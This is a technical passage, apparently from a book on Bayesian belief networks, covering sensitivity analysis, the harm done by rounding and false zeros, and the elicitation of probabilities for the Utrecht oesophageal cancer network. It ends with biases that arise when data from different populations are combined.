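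Take a disease with a prevalence of 0.01 and a test that detects it with probability 0.9. Let x be the test's false-positive rate, the probability of a positive result in a healthy person. Bayes's rule gives

Pr(disease | positive) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99x)

| False-positive rate x | Probability of disease after a positive test |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 0.154 |
| 0.01 | 0.476 |

Lowering the false-positive rate by the first five percentage points raises the conclusion by 7 points, and lowering it by the next four raises the conclusion by another 32. With the false-positive rate at 0.10, raising the test's sensitivity from 0.8 to 1 only moves the conclusion from 0.075 to 0.092. A builder with one hour of an expert's time should therefore use it to estimate how often healthy patients test positive.

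The formula has the same shape in every belief network. The probability of a set of observations is a sum of products of table entries, and each product contains x once, or 1 − x once, or neither. The sum is therefore a straight line in x. A conclusion divides one such sum by another, so

Pr(a | e) = (c₁x + c₂) / (c₃x + c₄)

where the four constants depend on the rest of the network. For the medical test they are 0, 0.009, 0.99 and 0.009. As x grows, the curve either rises all the way or falls all the way, as *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) notes in using the method. If an expert gives a range for x, the builder therefore needs to calculate the conclusion only at the two ends.

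The method also works backwards, from a conclusion the expert rejects to the changes that would correct it. Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, describe SamIam, a program that does this, and test it on a larger version of the fire alarm network. Given a report of smoke but no report of people leaving the building, the network gave fire a probability of 0.25, and they thought it should be at least 0.5. SamIam found five probabilities that could each be changed alone to achieve this. Two of the changes were sensible: raising the prior for fire from 0.01 to 0.03, or lowering the probability of smoke without fire from 0.01 to 0.003. The others were absurd, such as a prior of 0.8 for tampering.

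Numbers can also interact. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, use a small network in which metastatic cancer can cause a brain tumour and raised blood calcium, and either can cause a coma. If x and y are the probabilities of the tumour and of raised calcium in cancer patients, the tables imply

Pr(coma) = 0.344 − 0.15 · (1 − x) · (1 − y)

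Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a coma by 15 points when y = 0 and by 3 points when y = 0.8. The result of varying x alone therefore depends on the value of y, which may itself be wrong. Analysts rarely vary more than two numbers at once, because the calculations become slow and the results hard to picture.

### A limit that holds in every network

Chan and Darwiche also proved how far a change in one number can move any conclusion. The number must belong to a two-valued variable and must not be 0 or 1. If it changes from p to p′, and a conclusion changes from q to q′ as a result, then

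|ln(q′ / (1 − q′)) − ln(q / (1 − q))| ≤ |ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) − ln(p / (1 − p))|

When one number changes, the log-odds of a conclusion never move further than the log-odds of that number. For the medical test, reducing x from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers its odds from 1/19 to 1/99, a factor of 5.21, and ln 5.21 is about 1.65. The odds of disease after a positive test are 0.009 / (0.99x), so they grow by a factor of five. Since ln 5 is about 1.61, this change is just under the limit of 1.65.

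The limit requires no calculation in the network, so a builder can use it before the other tables exist. Suppose a conclusion has probability 0.9 and must not fall below 0.85. The log-odds of a table entry can then change by up to 0.46. An entry of 0.5 could lie anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61 without pushing the conclusion below 0.85, but an entry of 0.01 would have to lie between 0.006 and 0.016. For a conclusion of 0.6 that must stay within 0.05 of that value, the allowed change in log-odds is less than half as large.

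This agrees with the robustness that Pradhan and colleagues observed, since many of their conclusions had probabilities close to 0 or 1. It also implies that the robustness should fail when table entries are close to 0 or 1 but the conclusion is not.

### Rounding and false zeros

Experts favour round numbers, which introduce a different kind of error. In the 1980s William Clancey and Gregory Cooper rounded the scores in MYCIN, a medical expert system that used "certainty factors" instead of probabilities. Its performance dropped noticeably only when they cut the scale from 1,000 steps to three or two.

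Onisko and Druzdzel (2011), in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, applied the same idea to Hepar II, the liver network, which has 70 variables and 2,139 probabilities. They rounded every probability to coarser and coarser scales and ran the network on the records of 699 real patients. They counted a diagnosis as correct when the network gave the patient's actual disease the highest probability. Then they replaced each zero created by rounding with a very small number, ε, and subtracted ε from the probability of the most likely outcome in the same distribution.

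| Values allowed | Zeros in the tables | Correct, with the zeros | Correct, with ε instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.01 | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Steps of 0.1 | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Steps of 0.2 | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 and 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding the probabilities to tenths halved the accuracy, almost entirely because small probabilities became zero. With only three values allowed, the network did about as well as picking one of the eleven diseases at random. As in the early diagnostic programs, a single zero rules out a disease regardless of the other evidence. QMR-DT missed a man's primary aldosteronism this way.

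The limit on log-odds doesn't help when a probability is changed to zero, because the log-odds of zero are infinite. Chan and Darwiche built a three-variable network in which lowering one probability from a tiny value to zero changes the probability of a conclusion from 0.5 to 0.

The size of ε hardly mattered. Onisko and Druzdzel got similar results with 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, including in three smaller networks they built from public medical data. So an expert who says something "never" happens need not work out whether it happens once in a thousand cases or once in ten thousand, as long as the table entry isn't zero. A true zero belongs only where the combination is impossible by definition, such as pregnancy in a man.

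They call the effect of rounding without zeros minimal, which is fair for tenths but too generous for the coarsest scale. There, the fall from 59.5% to 47.9% means about 80 more wrong diagnoses among the 699 patients.

### The right diagnosis with the wrong probability

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. In the medical test example, "no disease" remains the more likely answer at all three false-positive rates, because the probability of disease never reaches a half. A study that counted correct diagnoses would find that x makes no difference. But a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 10% would order one at x = 0.05 and not at x = 0.10.

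Rounding can distort probabilities badly without changing which diagnosis comes first. Suppose a finding occurs in 4% of patients with one disease and 12% of patients with another, so that it favours the second by three to one. After rounding to tenths, with ε = 0.001, it favours the second by a hundred to one. The ranking may well survive, because the finding already favoured the second disease, but the resulting percentage is too inaccurate to act on. Similarly, *Evidence and Scenario Sensitivities in Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2008) starts from the observation that programs that assume one disease per patient classify well even with inaccurate numbers.

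An average over many patients can hide large changes in single cases. Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the experiment of Pradhan and colleagues on Hepar II and found the same stability. The average probability of the true diagnosis even rose as the errors grew. They suspect this is because random errors make rare diseases look more common. If the odds of a disease with a prior of 0.01 are ten times too high or too low, the prior becomes 0.092 or 0.001, which average 0.046. In individual patients, however, the order of the diseases changed.

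They then counted correct diagnoses in eight networks, Hepar II and seven that they had learned from public medical data. Accuracy fell as σ grew, unlike the average, which was stable. Errors with σ below about 0.2 did little harm. An error of 0.2 turns 0.1 into 0.07 or 0.15, and a careful expert can hope to be that accurate. The 0.2 figure rests mainly on their earlier work with Hepar II, which raised σ in steps of 0.1, because the eight-network experiment went straight from 0 to 0.5.

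Other researchers also found networks less robust than CPCS. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested three networks for diagnosing faults in airplane systems and found some more sensitive than earlier work had suggested. Van der Gaag and colleagues report that analyses of real networks have found conclusions that are very sensitive to single numbers. CPCS may have been unusually robust because it used noisy-OR throughout. Henrion and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other kinds of table, or to networks that predict effects instead of diagnosing causes.

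Whether errors share a direction matters as much as their size. Suppose ten findings bear on a conclusion with probability 0.5, and each contributes an error of 0.46 in natural log-odds, equivalent to σ = 0.2. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and their typical sum is 0.46 × √10, or about 1.5. That moves the probability to roughly 0.81 or 0.19. If all ten errors have the same sign, they add up to 4.6 and move it to 0.99 or 0.01. Adding independent noise to a network therefore cannot test the effect of an expert who consistently remembers severe cases, or of taking every figure from the same unusual hospital.

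Onisko and Druzdzel simulated two systematic errors. To simulate overconfidence, they lowered the smallest probability in each distribution and raised the largest by the same amount. To simulate underconfidence, they did the reverse. With σ = 0.5, a typical overconfident error turns 0.1 and 0.9 into 0.03 and 0.97, while an underconfident one turns them into 0.26 and 0.74. In all eight networks, overconfidence did the least harm and underconfidence the most, with random errors in between. Overconfidence exaggerates the strength of evidence but usually doesn't change its direction, which probably explains why the first-ranked disease so often stayed first.

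This helps network builders, since experts tend to be overconfident. But the simulated overconfidence never produced a probability of zero, because errors in log-odds cannot. A real expert can write 0% for something that does happen, which is the error that ruined the rounded versions of Hepar II. Counting correct diagnoses also doesn't penalize a probability of 97% where 90% is right.

### Which numbers deserve more care

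Earlier work studied whether networks are robust, while recent work calculates how robust a particular conclusion is. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) defines the robustness of each prediction as the smallest disturbance of the probabilities at which the predicted class could change. In the earlier appendicitis example, a patient with one sign of tenderness was 2.3 times as likely to have appendicitis as to have pain with no apparent cause, and a patient with two independent signs was 9.1 times as likely. Both patients get the same diagnosis, but much smaller errors could reverse the first patient's diagnosis.

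*Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) treats every table entry as uncertain and calculates the resulting variance of a conclusion. Its experiments used 70 published networks of two-valued variables. For one network, the paper ranked the entries by how much the variance of a conclusion would fall if more data cut that entry's variance to a tenth.

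The medical test shows why a ranking of this kind can differ from one by slope alone. Let the false-positive rate be 0.05, and suppose the standard errors are 0.002 for the prevalence, 0.01 for the false-positive rate and 0.05 for the test's sensitivity. An approximate calculation multiplies each standard error by the slope of the conclusion at that point:

| Number | Slope | Standard error | Effect on the conclusion | Fall in variance if the number's variance drops to a tenth |
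|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 13.1 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 44% |
| False-positive rate | −2.6 | 0.01 | −0.026 | 43% |
| Sensitivity of the test | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 3% |

Judged by slope alone, the prevalence matters five times as much as the false-positive rate. When we also account for how well each number is already known, the two deserve equal effort, and further work on the test's sensitivity would achieve almost nothing. Builders of a cancer network had already planned to work this way in the late 1990s, starting with rough numbers and refining only the influential ones.

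## 1999 to 2002: asking two oncologists for every number

That cancer network was for tumours of the oesophagus (the gullet). Linda van der Gaag and Silja Renooij of Utrecht University built it with the psychologist Cilia Witteman and two specialists in gastrointestinal cancer, B.M.P. Aleman and B.G. Taal of the Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam. The two specialists supplied its probabilities. The institute's hospital treated about 80 patients with the disease each year and chose their therapy by a standard protocol that considered only a few factors. One patient in four developed complications from the treatment, some serious. The team wanted the network to predict, for each patient, the results of every available treatment, from removing the oesophagus to placing a prosthesis that only makes swallowing easier.

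Building the graph was easier than getting the probabilities. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2002) report in *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* that the graph took eleven interviews of two to four hours, in which they asked the oncologists what could cause a given effect and what signs a given cause could produce. The full network has over 70 variables and needs more than 4,000 probabilities. The team started with a part that works on its own and needs 900 probabilities, in 267 distributions. Its 39 variables describe the tumour, how deeply it has grown into the wall of the oesophagus, how far it has spread, and what the diagnostic tests show. The network uses these to calculate the stage of the cancer, from I (least advanced) through IIA, IIB, III and IVA to IVB.

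### What the literature and the files left out

Many studies of the disease had been published, but hardly any of their figures could be used in the network's probability tables. Papers often reported how often a symptom occurs in patients with a certain cause, but not in patients without it. In the medical test example, the missing kind of figure had the largest effect on the conclusion.

Other figures were the reverse of the conditional probabilities the network needed. A typical paper stated that 70% of patients with oesophageal cancer are smokers, while the network needed the probability that a smoker develops the cancer. Bayes's rule could have converted such a figure using other figures for the same population, but researchers often did not describe their patients properly, or had studied patients very unlike those the network was for. No paper gave probabilities for the disease's unobservable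 intermediate states.

The hospital's files held too little data to supply the network's probabilities. The team collected the records of 185 patients from 1978 to 1985, of which 156 gave the stage of the cancer. Oesophageal cancer is rare in the Netherlands, so the team could not build a collection that was both large and recent. The 156 files held an average of 15 findings per patient. Thirteen of the 39 variables did not appear in the files, and some combinations of values never occurred. For example, no patient had an ulcerating tumour shorter than 5 cm that did not encircle the oesophagus, although such tumours exist. The result of one ultrasound examination alone needed 80 probabilities. The team decided to keep the files for testing the network and to get all the numbers from the two oncologists.

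### A year of unsuccessful interviews

Neither oncologist had much experience expressing clinical knowledge as probabilities. For more than a year, on and off, the team tried the decision analysts' standard techniques with them, and each failed for a different reason.

The probability scale was a horizontal line marked 0, 50 and 100. For each kind of tumour, the oncologists marked four probabilities on the same line: that the patient could swallow solid food, puréed food at best, only liquids, or nothing. The builders hoped that seeing the four marks together would stop the oncologists from setting them all too high. The oncologists said that the line gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to space their marks so that they looked neat. But the four probabilities must add up to 100%, and marks spread evenly along the whole line, at 20, 40, 60 and 80, add up to 200%.

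The questions themselves were in mathematical notation, for example:

Pr(Passage = liquid | Circumference = circular ∧ Shape = polypoid ∧ Length > 10 cm)

The oncologists could not remember what belonged on each side of the vertical bar in a conditional probability, even in later interviews. Anyone who swaps the two sides gives the inverse probability, P(B | A) instead of P(A | B).

The builders then tried frequencies, asking the oncologists to imagine 100 patients with a polypoid, circular tumour longer than 10 cm and say how many could swallow liquids at best. But the hospital needed more than a year to see 100 patients with oesophageal cancer of any kind, so the oncologists could not picture 100 with that particular tumour.

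Gambles were the least popular method. A fuller report on the project, *Probabilities for a Probabilistic Network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2001), reproduces one of them. In the first lottery, the oncologists would win a two-week holiday if a patient's tumour was longer than 10 cm and a chocolate bar if it was not. In the second, they would win the holiday with a probability that the interviewer set. The oncologists found many of the lotteries hard to imagine, because the situations were rare or the bets unethical. Renooij gives the example of winning a holiday if a patient dies. Gambles were also slow. At five choices per number, the full network would have required 20,000.

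The team thought that more training would have solved some of these problems, but not the problem of time.

### Sentences, words and numbers on one sheet

They instead designed a method that presents each probability as a short description of a patient. One question describes a patient with a polypoid tumour shorter than 5 cm and asks how likely it is that the tumour has grown into the muscle layer of the wall, but no further. The wording is "how likely" instead of "how many out of 100", so the oncologists did not have to imagine a crowd of patients with a rare tumour.

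Next to each question is a vertical line with seven words or phrases on one side and seven numbers on the other:

| Words | Number |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

Renooij and Witteman describe the four studies behind the anchors in *Talking probabilities*. In the first, people listed the Dutch expressions they normally used for probabilities, and the researchers kept the seven most common. A second group ranked the seven and largely agreed on the order. A third compared them in pairs and judged how close they were in meaning. The researchers converted these judgments into numbers by fixing "certain" at 100% and "impossible" at 0%. In the fourth study, people made the same decisions whether they received the probabilities as words or as numbers. The team printed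 the words near the numbers rather than level with them, because the words were not meant as exact translations.

The oncologists thought in words when they were unsure and in numbers when they knew a kind of patient well, and they relied more on numbers as the interviews went on. Having both words and numbers on the scale also prevented a misunderstanding. Oncologists hardly ever tell a patient that something is impossible, so they say "improbable" for events with a probability of 5% or less. On a scale with words alone, the builders would have recorded these probabilities as 15%.

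The builders put the questions for each distribution on the same sheet or on consecutive sheets, which the oncologists spread out on the table. The oncologists first answered the question they found easiest, then divided the rest of the 100% among the others. If they were sure that 10% of a group had tumours invading neighbouring organs, for instance, they had 90% to distribute over the three shallower depths. The builders told them that rough answers would do, because a sensitivity analysis would later find the numbers that needed more work.

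The two oncologists discussed each question and marked one answer they agreed on. This let them correct each other but left no record of how much they had disagreed at first. Renooij notes that in such discussions one expert may dominate or feel pressure to conform.

### "Ten per cent worse off"

During the interviews the oncologists began to take shortcuts. After giving the distribution of the depth of invasion for small polypoid tumours, they said that patients with ulcerating tumours of the same length were 10% worse off. The builders called these statements trends and encouraged the oncologists to use more of them.

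A trend needs an exact meaning before it can fill a row. Depth of invasion has four grades, T1 to T4. After consulting the oncologists, the builders took the statement to mean that, of the patients at each grade, 10% would have been one grade deeper if their tumour had been ulcerating. If x₁ to x₄ are the probabilities for polypoid tumours, the probabilities for ulcerating ones are

y₁ = x₁ − 0.1x₁
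y₂ = x₂ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₁
y₃ = x₃ − 0.1x₃ + 0.1x₂
y₄ = x₄ + 0.1x₃

Here is the calculation for an illustrative distribution:

| Depth | Polypoid | Move to the next grade | Arrive from the grade before | Ulcerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | | 0.18 |
| T2 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| T3 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| T4 | 0.10 | | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The new row always adds up to 1, because the trend only moves patients between grades. A trend is also a qualitative influence with a stated size. The share of patients at T2 or deeper rises from 0.80 to 0.82, the share at T3 or deeper from 0.50 to 0.53, and the share at T4 from 0.10 to 0.14, so the influence is positive at every threshold.

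"Ten per cent worse" could also have meant, for instance, that the probability of T4 rises by ten percentage points, to 0.20. Renooij therefore advises interviewers to write down carefully what the expert means. Any error in the first row carries over to the second, because the builder calculates the second row from the first.

The oncologists gave trends for 12 of the 39 variables, with shifts of up to 20% in either direction. These trends supplied 65 distributions and 241 of the 900 probabilities, or 27%.

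### Nine hundred numbers in ten hours

The oncologists gave 150 to 175 probabilities an hour. Covering this whole part of the network took five interviews of about two hours each, including explanations. The builders spent about ten hours preparing the sheets for each interview and another two to five hours processing the answers, or 60 to 75 hours in all. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013), the first account of the method, written in 1999, describes the preparation time as well spent because the oncologists then gave their probabilities so easily.

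The new method was probably not the only reason for the improvement. By then the oncologists had spent a year getting used to probabilities, and van der Gaag and colleagues noticed that they seemed less daunted by the task. The sentences also reminded the oncologists of particular patients and published cases, which made the questions easier to answer but could have biased the answers through the availability heuristic.

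Of the 900 probabilities, 312 were 0 and 100 were 1, together 46%. The stage of a cancer is defined by its depth and spread, so all 144 entries in the table for the stage had to be 0 or 1. That leaves 268 zeros and ones among the other 756 entries, or 35%.

Some of those zeros may be wrong, because the lowest anchor on the scale is labelled "(almost) impossible" but is placed at 0. An oncologist who meant "hardly ever" may have left a zero in the table, the error that halved the number of correct diagnoses in Hepar II. The stage variable has six values and 24 distributions, each with five zeros, so 192 of the 312 zeros were in other tables. The oncologists said they had not wanted to give probabilities very close to 0% or 100%. Still, a builder using this scale today could replace every zero that is not true by definition with a small number, as Onisko and Druzdzel did.

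Van der Gaag and colleagues suspected that the oncologists had been drawn to the anchors, the numbers printed on the scale. Of the probabilities that the oncologists gave directly and that were neither 0 nor 1, 20% fell exactly on an anchor. The effect seems mild, because the three most common of these directly given probabilities were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02, which were not on the scale. The oncologists also asked for an extra anchor at 40%, but gave that answer only seven times.

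### Comparing the answers with the files

The patient files now served as a check. They allowed an estimate of 368 of the 900 probabilities. The team calculated a 95% confidence interval for each estimate p from n patients as

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Of the 66 patients who could swallow only liquids, half had lost more than 10% of their weight, which gives an interval from 0.38 to 0.62. Of the five patients who could swallow nothing, three had lost that much, and the interval runs from 0.17 to 1.

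The oncologists' answer fell inside the interval for 250 of the 368 estimates, or 68%. The intervals were 0.25 wide on average, so an answer could be off by ten percentage points and still fall inside. If the oncologists had known the exact probabilities for these patients, about 95% of their answers should have been inside.

However, the formula can also be unfair to the oncologists. If none of ten patients has a certain symptom, the estimate and the width of the interval are both 0, so an oncologist who says 2% counts as wrong. Yet if the true probability is 2%, a group of ten patients will include no case about four times out of five. The formula favours the oncologists where an entry is 0 by definition, because they match the files automatically. The 68% is therefore only a rough sign that most answers were of the right order of magnitude. The files were not fully independent evidence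 either, because the oncologists and their colleagues had treated these patients, although more than a decade earlier.

The trends did less well. The team could test 23 of the 65 by comparing both the starting distribution and the calculated one with the files:

| | Calculated distribution fits the files | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution fits the files | 8 | 7 |
| It does not | 5 | 3 |

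Both distributions fitted the files in eight cases. In a ninth, the shift agreed with the files but the oncologists' starting distribution did not. The files therefore supported 9 of the 23 trends, or 39%. For four of the other 14, a weaker shift or one in the opposite direction would have fitted. Many of these comparisons involved very few patients, and van der Gaag and colleagues drew no conclusion from them. Using a trend saves an expert a lot of time, but these results don't show that the calculated rows are as good as rows the expert fills in directly.

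### From 51% to 85%

The last check was the network's diagnosis of the stage. For each of the 156 patients, the team entered the symptoms and test results and compared the most probable stage with the one in the file. The two agreed for 80 patients, or 51%. (The 1999 account reports an earlier test in which they agreed for 94 of 155.)

The team then went through the files with the oncologists and found several problems. The oncologists now thought the recorded stage was wrong for ten patients. In other cases, surgeons had found a deeper tumour than the scans showed, and the file combined the findings from before the operation with the stage from after it. Many files also stated whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes near the coeliac trunk, an artery in the upper abdomen, without naming the test that showed this. The network had only one test for these nodes, a recent surgical procedure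 that most of these patients could not have had.

The team corrected the files and added three variables, two for other tests of those nodes and one for a test of the lymph nodes in the neck. Where a file stated a fact without a test, they entered it as the result of one of the new tests or directly as a fact. In the second test, the network agreed with the files for 132 patients, or 85%. Van der Gaag and colleagues give the results for each stage:

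| Recorded stage | Correct in the first test | Correct in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| IIA | 34 of 37 | 37 of 38 |
| IIB | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| III | 24 of 44 | 35 of 47 |
| IVA | 6 of 42 | 35 of 39 |
| IVB | 14 of 25 | 23 of 26 |
| All | 80 of 156 | 132 of 156 |

More than half of the improvement was in stage IVA, so the missing information about lymph nodes was probably the main fault. In 11 of the 24 remaining errors, the network placed a stage III patient in stage IIA, a mistake that matters for the choice of treatment.

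The rise from 51% to 85% is weak evidence of how good the oncologists' probabilities were, because these hardly changed between the two tests, while the files, the graph and the information entered did. Some of the new information also nearly determined the answer. The doctor who recorded the stage had usually also recorded whether the cancer had spread, and once the network has that fact, the stage follows largely from a table of zeros and ones.

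The team corrected every file, whether or not the network had been right about the patient, so that the corrections would not favour the network. But they chose the three new variables after seeing where the network had failed, and tested it on the same patients. It would probably have scored below 85% on new patients. Both figures are well above the 30% a program would score by always answering "stage III". Van der Gaag and colleagues called the result preliminary and asked for larger studies.

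### Did the words help?

The scale was only one part of the method, so the oesophagus project could not show how much the scale contributed. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, tested it separately. They sent 15 short cases to 300 Dutch general practitioners and received 86 replies. Each doctor answered some questions on the double scale, some on a scale with only words and some on a scale with only numbers.

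In the twelve cases that asked for a single probability, the scale made no significant difference to the doctors' answers or to their confidence in them. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so there was no way to tell whether any scale was more accurate. Asked which scale they would choose for another 500 questions, 34 doctors chose numbers, 26 the double scale and 20 words. The least experienced doctors tended to prefer words and the most experienced tended to prefer numbers, which agrees with the oncologists' remark that they used words when they were unsure.

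A more serious problem occurred with every scale. In the three cases that asked for the probability of every possible diagnosis, the answers added up to far more than 100%. In one case, the average answers for two diagnoses and "other" added up to 122%. When the researchers split "other" into three further diagnoses and a smaller "other", the total rose to 182%. Witteman and colleagues advise interviewers to ask for a whole distribution at once and to insist that it adds up to 100%. The oncologists had worked this way, with all the questions for a distribution in front of them.

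People differ widely in what they understand by words such as "probable", so a scale with words alone is risky. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people that used a scheme giving each verbal expression a numerical range. People's interpretations matched the scheme more closely when they saw numbers, or words with numbers, than when they saw only words. The experiment tested how people understand others' probabilities, not how they give their own, but it supports keeping numbers on the scale. Later projects have used the double scale for pneumonia in patients on ventilators, veterinary diagnosis and waste-water treatment.

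### The rate for "not a smoker"

Even when a question is clearly worded, an expert may answer a different one. Celeux, Corset and colleagues (2009), in *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions*, built a network of 22 variables for part of a coolant pump in French nuclear plants. They noticed that experts have particular trouble estimating probabilities when a cause is absent. When asked how often throat cancer occurs in non-smokers, most ignore this condition and give the rate for the whole population.

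Suppose that 30% of people smoke, and that throat cancer affects 1% of all people and 3% of smokers. The rate for non-smokers is then (0.01 − 0.3 × 0.03) / 0.7, or about 0.14%. An expert who gives the overall rate of 1% for non-smokers is about seven times too high. The error is very small when the cause is rare. If only 1% of people smoked, the correct rate for non-smokers would be 0.98%.

Celeux and colleagues catch the mistake by asking for more than they need. The experts give the overall probability of every variable, and its probability for each value of one parent at a time. The overall probability of the child must equal the average over each parent:

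Pr(d) = Pr(d | a) · Pr(a) + Pr(d | ¬a) · Pr(¬a)

With the wrong answer for non-smokers, the right-hand side gives 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 1.6%, but the expert said 1%. Experts find it hardest to give the probability of an effect when its cause is absent, so the builder can usually drop that answer and calculate it from the others.

The builder has to choose carefully which number to change. In one example from Celeux and colleagues, a parent has three values with probabilities 0.33, 0.66 and 0.01, and the expert gives the child probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30 for these values. The weighted average is about 0.18, but the expert puts the child's overall probability at 0.25. Because the last number applies to only 1% of cases, closing the gap by changing it alone would mean raising it to 6.85, which is impossible for a probability. Raising the second number from 0.25 to 0.35 is enough.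 They therefore adjust the numbers that apply to the most cases and then return to the expert.

They used the same simple questions to avoid long tables. If the parents are independent of each other, both in general and among cases where the child is present, then

Pr(d | a, b) = Pr(d | a) · Pr(d | b) / Pr(d)

This cut the number of probabilities from 381 to 69, and for one variable from 192 to 7. The assumption is strong and can produce impossible probabilities. If each of two causes alone gives the effect a probability of 0.5 and the effect's overall probability is 0.2, the formula gives 1.25 for both together. After seeing the first results, the experts rejected the assumption in some places, asking to add nine dependences and supplying the extra probabilities.

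Celeux and colleagues also interviewed their experts one by one, so that no expert's answers would influence another's. The Utrecht team had interviewed its two oncologists together. Separate interviews show how much experts disagree, but they take more of the experts' time, and the builder then has to combine the answers.

### Losing one's place in a large table

The Utrecht team could spread its questions out on sheets of paper because each distribution had only a few. Most builders type probabilities into a program, and the table for a variable with ten parents doesn't fit on a screen. *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (Wang and Druzdzel, 2013), which dates from 2000, reviewed the programs then available. In some, users had to scroll back and forth through a huge table. In another, they chose a value for each parent from a menu and saw one distribution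 at a time, so they could easily forget to fill in a combination. Another drew the whole table as a tree and shrank it to fit the screen, which made large trees unreadable. Users of very large spreadsheets had the same trouble, and some drew paper maps to find their way.

Wang and Druzdzel built two tools for GeNIe, their group's program for belief networks. One shows a conditional probability table as a tree in which users can collapse any branch they are not working on, and the other lets them shrink columns of an ordinary table in the same way. Users can also change the order of the parents to suit the way they think.

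The tree can reduce the number of questions as well as the amount of scrolling. In the HIV network, condom use makes no difference to people who do not have intercourse. A user who puts intercourse above condom use in the tree can select the "no intercourse" branch for people who share needles and fill both of its rows with one answer. If a variable has ten two-valued parents and one value of the first parent makes all the others irrelevant, a single answer fills 512 rows.

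Users of the program set probabilities by dragging the edges of a pie chart or bar graph. When one probability changes, the program adjusts the others in proportion so that the total stays at 100%. Automatic adjustment had frustrated users of earlier programs because it changed numbers they were already happy with, so Wang and Druzdzel let users lock a probability before moving the rest. The oncologists had followed the same procedure, fixing the easiest probability first and then distributing what remained.

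In their test, people who used the bar graph were 11% more accurate and 41% faster than people who typed numbers, and 3% more accurate and 35% faster than people who used the pie chart. The experiment compared only ways of entering a distribution. The evidence that the trees help users find their place is a questionnaire in which participants said they valued them. The program gave every new variable equal probabilities by default, so users could not see which rows they had filled in. Users also still had to type very small probabilities, because nobody can distinguish 0.00001 from 0.000001 by the length of a bar.

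## 2003: figures taken from different populations

All the numbers in the oesophagus network came from two oncologists at one hospital. Most builders combine several sources, for example a national yearbook for the prevalence of a disease and hospital records for its symptoms. In *Combining Knowledge from Different Sources in Causal Probabilistic Models*, Druzdzel and Díez (2003) showed that combining two such sources can give a badly wrong answer even when each is correct. They had met the problem in their own medical systems and at first disagreed about it. As far as they knew, nobody writing about belief networks had mentioned it before.

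### One town and its hospital

In their example, two hospital doctors build a network with a disease and its main symptom. It needs the prevalence of the disease and the sensitivity and specificity of the symptom. The doctors calculate the sensitivity and specificity from the records of 967 patients at their hospital. One wants to use the hospital's prevalence too, which is 730 out of 967, or 75%. The other objects that many patients are in hospital because of the symptom, so the network would count the symptom twice. They settle on the prevalence in the town, 0.01597, from an epidemiological study.

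The town has 94,156 inhabitants:

| | Town, disease | Town, no disease | Hospital, disease | Hospital, no disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 972 | 84 | 729 | 63 |
| No symptom | 532 | 92,568 | 1 | 174 |
| Total | 1,504 | 92,652 | 730 | 237 |

The hospital sensitivity is 729/730 = 0.99863 and the hospital specificity is 174/237 = 0.73418. With the town's prevalence, Bayes's rule gives the probability of disease in a patient with the symptom as

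0.99863 × 0.01597 / (0.99863 × 0.01597 + 0.26582 × 0.98403) = 0.057

The correct figure is 972 out of 1,056, or 0.920. It is the same in the hospital, where 729 of the 792 patients with the symptom have the disease.

The error arises because admission depends on the symptom. The hospital admits three out of four people who have the symptom and one in 532 of those who don't. Of the 532 people who have the disease without the symptom, one is in hospital, so the sensitivity rises from 0.646 in the town to 0.999 in the hospital. Nearly all healthy people without the symptom also stay at home, so the specificity falls from 0.999 to 0.734. This can happen even if the patients don't differ from their neighbours in age, diet or genes.

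*Criteria for Combining Knowledge from Different Sources in Probabilistic Models* (Druzdzel and Díez, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, shows the mistake in terms of odds. Multiplying the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity, gives the odds after the symptom is known.

| | Town figures | Hospital figures | Town prevalence, hospital symptom figures |
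|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of disease beforehand | 0.0162 | 3.08 | 0.0162 |
| Likelihood ratio of the symptom | 713 | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Odds of disease with the symptom | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.061 |
| Probability | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.057 |

Among hospital patients the symptom is weak evidence, because the high hospital prevalence already reflects it. The doctor who worried about counting the symptom twice was therefore mistaken, and the compromise left out most of the symptom's evidence. The mixed odds equal the correct odds multiplied by Pr(admitted | no disease) / Pr(admitted | disease), here 0.00256 / 0.485, or about 1/190. The opposite mixture, hospital prevalence with town sensitivity and specificity, would give 99.95%.

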